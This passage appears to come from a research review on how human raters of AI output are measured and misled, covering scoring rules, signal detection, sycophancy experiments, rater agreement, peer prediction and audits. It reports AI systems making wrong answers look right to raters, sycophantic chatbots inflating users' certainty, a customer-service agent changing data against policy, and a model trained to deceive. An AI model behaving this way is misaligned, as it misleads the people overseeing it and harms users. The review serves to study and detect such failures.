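Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% confidence whenever p, the probability that the rater's verdict is correct, is above 1/6, and more than admitting doubt whenever p is above 1/8. A rater chooses the verdict she thinks more likely, so p is at least 1/2 and claiming certainty always pays best on average. A student who chose a verdict by tossing a coin could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying she wasn't sure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this payment scheme is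 not a proper scoring rule.

A student who worked this out would have claimed 100% every time, and her confidence would have carried no information. Most students evidently did not, because the increase in wrongly approved programs after RLHF came mainly at 75%. A student who was 75% sure and said so cut her expected pay from $7 to $3.50. The confidence ratings therefore seem to mix belief with caution and with how closely each student had studied the payments, so a Brier score calculated from them would mean little. Comparing ratings before and after RLHF is safer because the payments were the same for both, though anyone who always claimed certainty could not have shown a change. In the reading task, pay did not depend on confidence, so readers had no financial reason to choose carefully between 75% and 100%.

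Wen and colleagues could have paid raters $9 minus $8 times the squared error of their stated confidence. A certain rater would still earn $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who said 75% would earn $8.50 or $4.50, and one who said 50% would earn $7 either way. Raters would then maximize their expected pay by reporting their confidence honestly, but they would have less incentive to work. A student who starts out guessing and studies the program until she knows the answer would raise her expected pay from $7 to $9, compared with $5 to $9 under the actual rule. Doubling the multiplier would restore the incentive, but a confident mistake would then cost her $7 of her own money. Researchers who want both effort and honest confidence may have to pay for them separately.

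### Leniency and lost discrimination

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become easier to satisfy, or because they can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Firmer instructions might fix leniency, but raters who can't tell the difference need more time, better tools or more expertise.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, which she could in principle place on a single scale. Her impressions of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, with a lower average for wrong answers. She approves an answer when her impression of it exceeds some threshold.

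Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Leniency is the position of the threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between the averages, and a lower c means a more lenient rater. Let H be the share of correct answers she approves and F the false approval rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve (z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1).

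The invented raters from earlier judged 100 answers before training on approval and 100 afterwards. Before training, they approved 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so d′ was 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.10. After training, they approved 84% and 66%, so d′ was 0.99 − 0.41, or about 0.58. Their threshold also fell, from −0.29 to −0.70. We can use the model to calculate what would have happened if only d′ or only the threshold had changed.

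| Invented raters, 100 answers | d′ | c | Approval rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.10 | −0.29 | 60% | 30 |
| Only leniency changes | 1.10 | −0.70 | 73% | 33 |
| Only discrimination changes | 0.58 | −0.29 | 61% | 39 |
| After training | 0.58 | −0.70 | 75% | 41 |

Leniency alone would have raised approval to about 73%, close to the 75% observed, but would have added only about three wrong verdicts. Lost discrimination alone would have added nine while hardly changing the approval rate. A developer who watched only approval would conclude that the raters had become more lenient and might ask them to be stricter, which would leave most of the added errors in place.

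A rater can appear more lenient even if she has not changed. If an AI system learns to make its right and wrong answers look better by the same amount, her ratings shift exactly as they would if she had lowered her threshold for judging an answer correct. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by also having her rate answers that the system did not write.

### How well people judge a chatbot's answers

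Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured calibration and discrimination. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

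People were mostly overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions, though this may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers sampled them so that the models' own confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only 55% and 50% of them right. Someone who correctly believed that chatbots are right more often than that on everyday questions would have looked overconfident.

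The choice of questions doesn't explain the results on discrimination as easily. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a rater gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models' internal probabilities had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. Under the bell-curve assumptions, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, which is lower than the invented raters' d′ after training. Most participants knew little about the academic subjects, so they had to rely on how the explanations sounded.

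In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the explanations. People were less confident when the explanation opened with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of the model's confidence alone). Length therefore has an effect like that of leniency, raising approval without improving discrimination.

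Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the explanation's tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. This was because participants followed the model 82% of the time and were less accurate than it when they chose a different answer (33% against 39%). The matching tone helped them recognize which answers to doubt, but not find the right ones. That would still help a rater, who can send doubtful answers to someone else.

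People also misjudge the work they produce with a chatbot's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about 13, three points better than people in an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their score by four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 452 people, which included its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

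Those participants had to decide whether to accept the chatbot's reasoning, so overestimating their scores partly meant approving its wrong answers. They didn't notice the problem because their scores had improved. If someone gets three more answers right than she would have alone but thinks she got seven more, her score is better but her calibration is worse.

Not every study finds this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their score on a six-point test. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI assistance. The overall test found no significant difference between the groups in this underestimation, or in how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The 0.40-point gap between the no-AI and ordinary-AI groups is about two standard errors, which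 would be suggestive alone but is weak evidence when five groups allow ten such comparisons. If the gap is real, AI moved people's predictions closer to their scores.

### Certainty without progress

A chatbot can raise someone's confidence without telling her anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a model of a person who reasons perfectly but misunderstands where her evidence comes from.

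Suppose a person sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks the hidden rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or just "even numbers". Assume for illustration that 10 sets of numbers fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. If a chatbot picks a set at random from those that fit the true rule and gets 8, 10, 12, she should now favour the narrow rule by 100 to 1, because that set is 100 times likelier under it. But suppose she has told the chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it chose 8, 10, 12 to match. It would have offered that set whichever rule was true, so her odds should stay even. If she doesn't realise that the chatbot was matching her guess, she will still move to 100 to 1.

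Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many people in this position does not change. Each person, however, becomes more certain of the guess she happened to make.

They tested this on 557 people with a version of the number puzzle in which the true rule was "all three numbers are even". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another set of three numbers. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to choose the sets in different ways.

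| How the chatbot chose the sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

About 94% of people using the default chatbot had the wrong rule at the end, and the group's average confidence had risen. Fewer people in the random group finished the task, and 16.1% of that group gave no final confidence rating. Even if they had all kept their original confidence, the group's average would have fallen by about 48 points, so the effect does not depend on who dropped out. However, the puzzle is abstract and nothing was at stake.

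The sets chosen to fit people's guesses all obeyed the true rule, so they misled people without containing a single false example.

People can also become more certain after conversations about politics or personal conflicts, where there is no right answer to compare their certainty with. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made them more certain of their views, while disagreeable chatbots made them less certain. The agreeable chatbots' one-sided choice of facts accounted for the added certainty, and their praise accounted for people's enjoyment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found in experiments with 2,405 people that one conversation about a personal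 conflict could leave them more convinced that they were in the right. Neither result shows that people became overconfident about their opinions, because some may have had good reason to be more certain.

In a smaller experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree whatever the facts. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between versions. The study had no group that thought about the questions without a chatbot, so part of the rise may come from spending a few minutes on a topic.

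The versions differed most clearly in how often participants' confidence fell, which happened in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the unmodified model. The test across all four versions just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Participants were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it was expressed, because their instructions changed both. Either way, training on the satisfaction ratings would favour the version that less often lowered people's confidence.

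### Experts and planted errors

Scores can mislead raters, as arguments can, and many companies now give raters an AI system's assessment to work from. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when such an assessment is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and, without help, scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI system's score and reasons for each item, said how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score.

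The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with scores that were wrong by at least two points. Of these, 26 were valid tests, of which 9 praised too much and 17 criticised too much. The instructions warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention deliberate errors.

The experts usually agreed less with planted errors than with correct AI scores, and their agreement separated the two with an AUC of 0.77. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught four-point errors more often than two-point errors (55% against 29%).

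In signal detection terms, the experts missed so many errors partly because their threshold for objecting was high. They caught 44% of the errors with 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, a reasonable level of discrimination. If they had been neutral between objecting and accepting, the same discrimination would have let them catch about 71% of the errors, but they would also have objected to about 29% of the correct scores. A developer should therefore encourage raters to object more often where missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check.

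Experts usually kept their own scores. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI score was correct and 21% where it was a planted error. Among the revisions on planted errors, 17% moved toward the error, or about 11 of 312 ratings. That number is reassuringly small, but the study's design helped keep it low. Each expert settled on a score before seeing the AI's and so had something to compare it with, unlike a rater who sees the AI score first. The researchers also planted only errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

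The AI system also caught errors that the experts had missed. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

On the items without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Dong and colleagues warn that the AI may not have caused this improvement. The experts were scoring the same videos a second time, and no group rescored them without AI, so some of the gain could come from practice. The AI's comments also partly shaped the reference scores. Against references built only from the experts' unaided scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10.

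### Telling drift from fatigue and practice

Calibration drift is a change in a rater's calibration over time or with exposure to an AI system. The chatbot experiments are too short to show much drift. The number puzzle took a typical participant about five minutes and the logic problems took 42 minutes on average, while a paid annotator may rate the same system's answers for months.

Organisations that mark school essays have a similar problem called rater drift, in which people may become harsher or more lenient over weeks of marking, or start to give one feature of an essay more weight than another. They commonly include essays with an agreed score among those each marker receives, and watch whether the marks on those essays change. Researchers can use the same method, with two differences. The agreed score for an essay comes from other markers, so it shows only that someone has moved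 away from the panel, whereas an answer key shows that she has become less accurate. Unlike students, an AI system can also train on a rater's weaknesses.

A study of drift would use anchor answers that have known verdicts and that the AI system did not write. Raters would judge some of these anchors at intervals, mixed randomly into their ordinary work so that the raters can't recognise them. For several weeks, one group would rate answers with the system's arguments in view, while the other would rate the same answers without them. Both groups would then rate without the arguments.

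| Invented false approval rate on anchor answers | With AI arguments in weeks 2 to 4 | Without AI arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no arguments | 40% | 40% |
| Week 4 | 55% | 44% |
| Week 6, no arguments again | 50% | 44% |

The second group got worse by 4 points with no AI involved, perhaps because of tiredness or boredom. The first group got worse by 15 points, so the AI's arguments account for the other 11. Two weeks after the arguments stopped, 6 of those 11 points remained. A researcher needs the second group to avoid attributing all 15 points to the AI, and the return to unaided rating to find out whether the change lasts.

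Fatigue should build up within a session and ease after a night's rest, so the researcher can check for it by comparing ratings of anchors from the start and end of the same day. Practice should make both groups more accurate over the weeks. It can also hide drift, because a rater who is learning the task while an AI system misleads her may appear not to change. Raters may remember anchors they have seen, so it is better to prepare several sets of equal difficulty and vary their order across raters.

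The main difficulty is collecting enough judgements. The 11-point effect is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is about 1/√n if each group judges n wrong anchors at each point in time. To reduce that to 4 points, each group must judge 625 wrong anchors each time, or 25 from each of 25 raters. Each group must also judge 625 correct anchors each time if the study is to distinguish greater leniency from a reduced ability to tell correct anchors from wrong ones.

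## Agreement among raters, and cases without an answer key

Anchor answers need known verdicts, and nobody has one for much of what people ask AI systems. In those cases, researchers often show the same output to several raters and check whether they agree. People who make unrelated mistakes will seldom make the same one, so a verdict that most raters share probably reflects something in the output. But raters can also agree because they share a misconception or have all read the same persuasive paragraph.

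### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. Two raters who each approve 80% of answers at random will agree on 68% of them, because both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

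A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two pairs of raters can have the same percent agreement but very different kappas.

| Invented figures, 100 answers | Each rater approves 50 | Each rater approves 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 38 | 68 |
| Both reject | 38 | 8 |
| Only one approves | 24 | 24 |
| Observed agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
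| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people label 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled requests from customers of an airline or a shop. They agreed 84.2% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with a kappa of 0.686. They agreed 74.2% of the time on whether it had followed the company's policy, but kappa was only 0.306. Both people judged most of the conversations compliant, so they would have agreed on this question about 63% of the time by chance.

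For graded scores, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely one rater's scores rise and fall with another's. It doesn't measure how strict each rater is, so a rater who always scores two points below her colleague has a correlation of 1 with him even though they never give the same item the same score.

### Raters who share an error

In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the test suite. If two raters' verdicts were related only through whether the program was correct, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The actual correlation is far higher, so the raters must also have been responding to something else. Controlling for correctness leaves a correlation of (0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.51.

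The raters probably tried similar simple tests and looked for the same familiar bugs. Some of the remaining agreement may come from differences in how hard errors are to spot, since everyone notices a crash and nearly everyone misses a subtle error.

Agreement among raters limits how accurate they can be. If raters correlate with one another at 0.63 and each rater's individual quirks are unrelated to the truth, a typical rater can't correlate with the truth at more than √0.63, or about 0.79. Low agreement therefore shows that individual raters are unreliable, but raters can agree closely and still be wrong.

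Adding raters removes only the errors they don't share. The next example compares two cases in which each rater approves 40% of wrong answers. In the first, the raters' errors are independent. In the second, a persuasive argument fools every rater on a quarter of the wrong answers, and each rater independently approves 20% of the rest.

| Invented share of wrong answers approved | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors |
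|---|---|---|
| By all of 5 raters | 1% | 25% |
| By a majority of 5 raters | 32% | 29% |
| By a majority of 101 raters | 2% | 25% |

No number of extra raters gets the figure on the right below 25%, but a developer might miss this because a majority vote of five raters does about equally well in both cases. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which studies panels of language models, calls this limit the shared-error floor. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring the problem on cases with known answers by dividing the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepts by the share expected if its members erred independently. In the example, that is 25.0% divided by 1.02%, or about 24.

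Statistical methods can't solve this problem from the ratings alone. The Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement, assuming that raters' errors are independent given the true verdict. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that such a method finds a hidden category that explains the pattern, and that the outputs can't test the assumption that this category is the truth. If raters approve programs that look tidy, the method will estimate how well each rater detects tidiness.

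How much agreement tells us also depends on the form of the question. If raters can only approve or reject, all the mistaken raters give the same answer. If they work out their own answers and their mistakes vary widely, a wrong answer will rarely get most of the votes. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a precise condition for repeated answers from language models. If no single wrong answer ever attracts more than 1/L of the wrong votes, then, given enough votes, an answer with more than 1/L of the total must be right. If L is 3, a bare majority is more than enough. If L is 1, one wrong answer can attract all the mistaken votes, so no level of agreement is enough. In the paper's tests, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so an answer would typically need between 67% and 75% of the votes. An AI system that argues for one wrong answer pushes L toward 1, because the raters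 it misleads will tend to pick that answer.

### One suggestion shown to everyone

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how shared suggestions affect agreement among raters. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and raters chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

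| Share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators applied | Saw no suggestions | Saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 annotators | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 annotators | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Full agreement was most common when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident, although they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task. They didn't work faster, so haste doesn't explain why they accepted so many suggestions.

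Labels like these have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 led people toward better or worse labels. It does show that agreement can rise sharply without any new evidence about the excerpts. Researchers usually take high agreement as a sign of reliable labels, and here GPT-4's suggestions alone would have made the labels look reliable.

### Designs that make convergence informative

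For agreement to count as evidence, raters should differ in whatever might mislead them. In one design, half of the raters read an AI system's argument for answer A, half read one for answer B, and all of them can check the same passage.

| Invented share of raters choosing A | After an argument for A | After an argument for B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 85% | 80% |
| Question 2 | 85% | 20% |

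If the researchers had shown everyone the argument for A, the two questions would have looked the same. Because they used both arguments, they can see that on question 2 raters follow whichever argument they read. On question 1 the arguments hardly matter, so the agreement must come from the passage or from something raters believed beforehand. Debates, in which one rater hears both sides, use the same idea. The design is weaker if the system argues much better for one side for reasons unrelated to the truth.

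Another option is to give raters different AI assistants. How much this helps depends on how independent the assistants are, and choosing them from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among AI judges, which are language models that assess other models' outputs. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Of the combinations it tested, a mix of leading commercial models and openly released ones gave the most independent information.

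Raters can also differ in how much time or source material they have. If people with an hour reject an answer that people with three minutes approve, the hurried raters probably relied on a shortcut. The reading task of Wen and colleagues allows a rough comparison of this kind, because unhurried people set the answer key. But those people had also never read the AI system's arguments, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effect of persuasion. A cleaner test would vary only the time.

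More access is not always enough. Im studied 2,160 conversations from a public test of customer-service agents, in which a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. An AI judge also read each conversation twice. Its two verdicts agreed with each other 98.2% of the time but with the program's verdict only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed. Repeated verdicts from the same judge are the clearest example of ratings that agree without being independent.

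In 11 of the conversations that people labelled, the agent had changed customer data when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The AI judge passed all 11, even with the full policy document. With full transcripts instead of shortened ones, it passed 10 or 11, depending on whether it had the policy. A stronger model passed 6. Given the policy, that model caught all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly, so the policy seems mainly to have made it stricter. Im also tried a fixed rule that compared whether the request called for a data change with whether one had occurred. It caught all 11. The politeness of a conversation did not affect the rule's result, but someone had to specify in advance which requests called for a change.

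Comparing experts with lay raters helps when the experts' knowledge covers the likely mistake. General expertise may not be enough. All 12 people with teaching experience accepted the video on cell division that put DNA copying in the wrong phase. A cell biologist on the panel would probably have disagreed.

If part of the material has an answer key, researchers can see whether raters are moving toward or away from the correct answers. The table shows the share of raters who approve a wrong answer before and after they see an AI system's argument, along with the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree.

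| Invented change in approval of a wrong answer | Chance that two raters agree | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 10%: converge toward the truth | 50% → 82% | The argument informed raters, perhaps by pointing to evidence they had missed |
| 50% → 90%: converge on the error | 50% → 82% | The argument misled nearly everyone, perhaps through a common blind spot |
| 90% → 60%: diverge toward the truth | 82% → 52% | Some raters have noticed a shared mistake, and it is worth finding out who they are |
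| 10% → 40%: diverge toward the error | 82% → 52% | The argument works on some raters and not others, as with a chatbot that targets a vulnerable minority |

Agreement rises by the same amount whether raters converge on the truth or on the error. Without the answer key, a researcher would see only the middle column and could not tell which of the explanations beside it was right. Falling agreement can be a good sign if raters had previously agreed on a mistake.

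### When the answer key is weak

An answer key can be wrong too. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that people construct every ground truth through choices that could have gone differently. In one of their examples, researchers trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When they regrouped the same images into 5 broader types and trained a new program, it was right 92% of the time. The better key depends on the map's purpose, such as choosing a landing site.

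Another example is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones they were. If a chatbot correctly says that nobody knows whether one of these is safe to eat, the answer key counts the answer as wrong, and a careful rater who approves it adds to the false approval rate.

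Högberg and colleagues want researchers to report such choices and to treat a key as reliable only for particular uses. This doesn't undermine comparisons between ratings and ground truth in general. People also made choices when they wrote the test suites for the programming task, but the suites were independent of the raters and the AI system, and that independence matters more than perfection for detecting misleading output.

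The effect of errors in an answer key depends on which answers it mislabels. Suppose raters judge 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. They approve 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so the actual rate of false approval is 40%.

| Invented answer key | Wrong answers according to the key | Of these, raters approve | Measured false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50 | 20 | 40% |
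| 10 errors at random, half on correct answers and half on wrong ones | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| 10 errors, all on wrong answers that raters also approve | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Random errors in the answer key barely change the result. But if the people who wrote the key fell for the same argument as the raters, the key shares the raters' errors, and the problem looks much smaller than it is.

Labels made with an AI system's help carry this risk. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labelling of the excerpts with F1, which is 1 for perfect labelling and falls with both missed and unwarranted labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided people's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels had not changed. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Using one model's labels as the key for another doesn't solve the problem either, since Llama scored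 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its 0.44 against unaided people's.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Unaided people found 4 excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which made data one of the more common personal motivations.

On disputed tasks, people may reach agreement by changing the question they are answering. The two annotators in Im's study at first agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of conversations. They met, decided to judge only whether the final result complied with the policy, and separately relabelled everything. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both had become more likely to call a conversation compliant. They then discussed every remaining disagreement, 80 labels in 62 conversations, and recorded a reason for each decision.

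The labelling was careful, and the annotators could not copy the automatic verdicts because they never saw them. But they discussed only their disagreements, so any error they both made stayed in the labels. One annotator was Im and the other was a colleague from the same organisation, so they may well have shared some assumptions. On policy compliance, none of the automatic checks matched the final labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant", which matched an estimated 68.8% of them. Either the checks are poor at judging compliance or the labels are too uncertain for a good check to score well, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

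### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

When there is no answer key, a researcher can still give raters a reason to report what they think by paying each one for how much her report helps to predict another rater's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. Paying raters for agreement works badly, because if 90% of answers are good, a rater can approve everything without reading it and agree with her colleagues most of the time.

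In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, a separate predictor estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer served as the hint earns

log P(other's answer, given hers) − log P(other's answer).

Suppose the predictor predicts a 50% chance that a second rater will approve an answer, and raises this to 70% after receiving the first rater's approval. If the second rater approves, the first earns ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34. If not, she loses 0.51. When the 70% prediction is accurate, she earns 0.08 on average. A rater who approves everything never changes the prediction, so she earns nothing. The predictor is scored with a proper scoring rule.

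Under these payments, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all participants and predictors have the same prior, that is, the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Since real people don't, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy in large, diverse groups, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and vary within limits. With approve-or-reject answers, both limits on variation set to 1, a possible gain from lying of at most 0.1, and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,300 participants and as many predictors.

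The experiments used far fewer, so they test the method but not the guarantee. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used a single 135-million-parameter predictor to score answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. Training the deceptive model on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subject areas. This worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

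They separately tested whether scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when it was more than 100 times the predictor's size. Their intuition is that a well-informed participant can help a predictor guess what less informed participants will say, including their mistakes, but a poorly informed participant can't help it guess what better informed ones will say.

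For human raters, the more serious limitation is that peer prediction deals with lazy or lying raters by rewarding honesty, but misled raters are already reporting what they believe. If a fluent argument convinces a whole panel that a wrong answer is right, their reports can predict one another very well and earn high scores. The proof also doesn't cover groups who lie together, a problem that Qiu and colleagues leave to further research. If every participant swapped "correct" and "wrong" and the predictor knew, the reports would be exactly as informative about one another as before.

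### Auditing a small sample

Checking a sample of ratings by better means can reveal an error that all the raters share. The auditors might be experts with unlimited time and full access to the sources, who see neither the AI system's argument nor the raters' verdicts. Such checks are expensive, but even a small number can be informative. For example, a company with 10,000 ratings, of which 7,000 are approvals, might audit 200 approvals and 200 rejections chosen at random.

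| Invented audit | Approved outputs | Rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong, according to the auditors | 30 (15%) | 160 (80%) |
| Estimated wrong in total | 1,050 | 2,400 |

The estimated false approval rate is 1,050/(1,050 + 2,400), or 30%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The approval gap is 4.5 points, since raters approved 70% of the outputs and the audit implies that 65.5% were correct. The company needs to audit rejections as well, because auditing only approvals would show that 15% of them were mistaken but not how many wrong outputs the raters had caught.

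A purely random sample may miss rare but important cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest selecting records of an AI system's work for close reading from every score category, from extreme scores, from cases that barely passed or failed, and from those whose scores varied across repeated attempts. They also recommend oversampling rare, critical cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. Anyone who oversamples must weight the results afterwards. Im, for example, chose the 120 conversations partly by how the automatic checks disagreed, then weighted them to represent the full 2,160.

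An audit should include some outputs that raters agreed on as well as those they disputed, because errors shared by all raters appear in the unanimous cases. *JuryProbe* applies this to panels of AI judges. If unanimous mistakes on a set of known cases are much more common than independent errors would produce, it stops accepting claims on the panel's agreement alone and checks them against sources. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* similarly uses a small trusted set to choose between a majority vote and rules that give less weight to judges with similar errors.

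### Questions of value

Some questions aren't wholly about facts, such as whether a city should spend more on parks or on buses. If no answer is correct, an AI system can't mislead a rater by making their verdict less accurate. It can still make misleading factual claims in its argument, and researchers can check those in the usual way.

Researchers can also measure how far the system moves people. Suppose a chatbot moves people 15 points toward parks when told to favour parks, and 15 points toward buses when told to favour buses. Any agreement after these conversations mostly reflects the instructions. This doesn't prove manipulation, because good arguments for either side would have the same effect. Better evidence would come from asking people again a week later, after they have read the opposing case and learned how the chatbot chose its facts. If many withdraw their approval, the influence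 probably depended on something they don't accept.

The choice of raters also matters more when there is no answer key to correct for it. Högberg and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who trained a version of GPT-3 on feedback from 40 contractors and warned that these people did not represent everyone the system would affect. Schroeder and colleagues note that differences between annotators can be worth keeping on questions such as what counts as hate speech. If raters who used to disagree about such a question agree after seeing an AI system's suggestions, their ratings may have lost information.

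### Labelling manipulation directly

People could also label manipulation directly, without comparing ratings with ground truth. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this on conversations between language models and a simulated user. They defined 15 strategies, such as false urgency, invented evidence and excessive flattery, and scored each from 0 to 10, for a maximum of 150 per conversation. They trained 14 annotators and split them into seven pairs. Both members of a pair scored the same 240 conversations, for a total of 1,680.

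Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while an AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. Even two people who scored the same conversations had different scoring habits. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised the scores of each annotator and the AI judge by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread of the rater's scores. The correlation between human and AI scores was then 0.459.

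They take this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable, partly because the p-value is tiny. With 1,680 conversations, though, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.459 means the AI's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. Standardising also removes any disagreement about the overall amount of manipulation, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to release a model.

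Some of the spread probably comes from the strategies themselves. Annotators can settle whether a chatbot invented a statistic by looking for a source, but they may disagree about whether its empathy is excessive or just kind. They would probably agree more on separate questions about checkable events, such as whether the chatbot cited a study that doesn't exist or claimed a deadline that nobody had set, and auditors could verify the answers.

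## Persuasion toward true and false answers

Auditors who find that a chatbot cited a nonexistent study learn something about how it argued, but not whether it brought anyone closer to the truth. If a rater rejects an answer, reads an AI system's argument for it and then approves it, her change of mind alone doesn't show whether the argument informed or misled her.

### Where an argument leads and how it works

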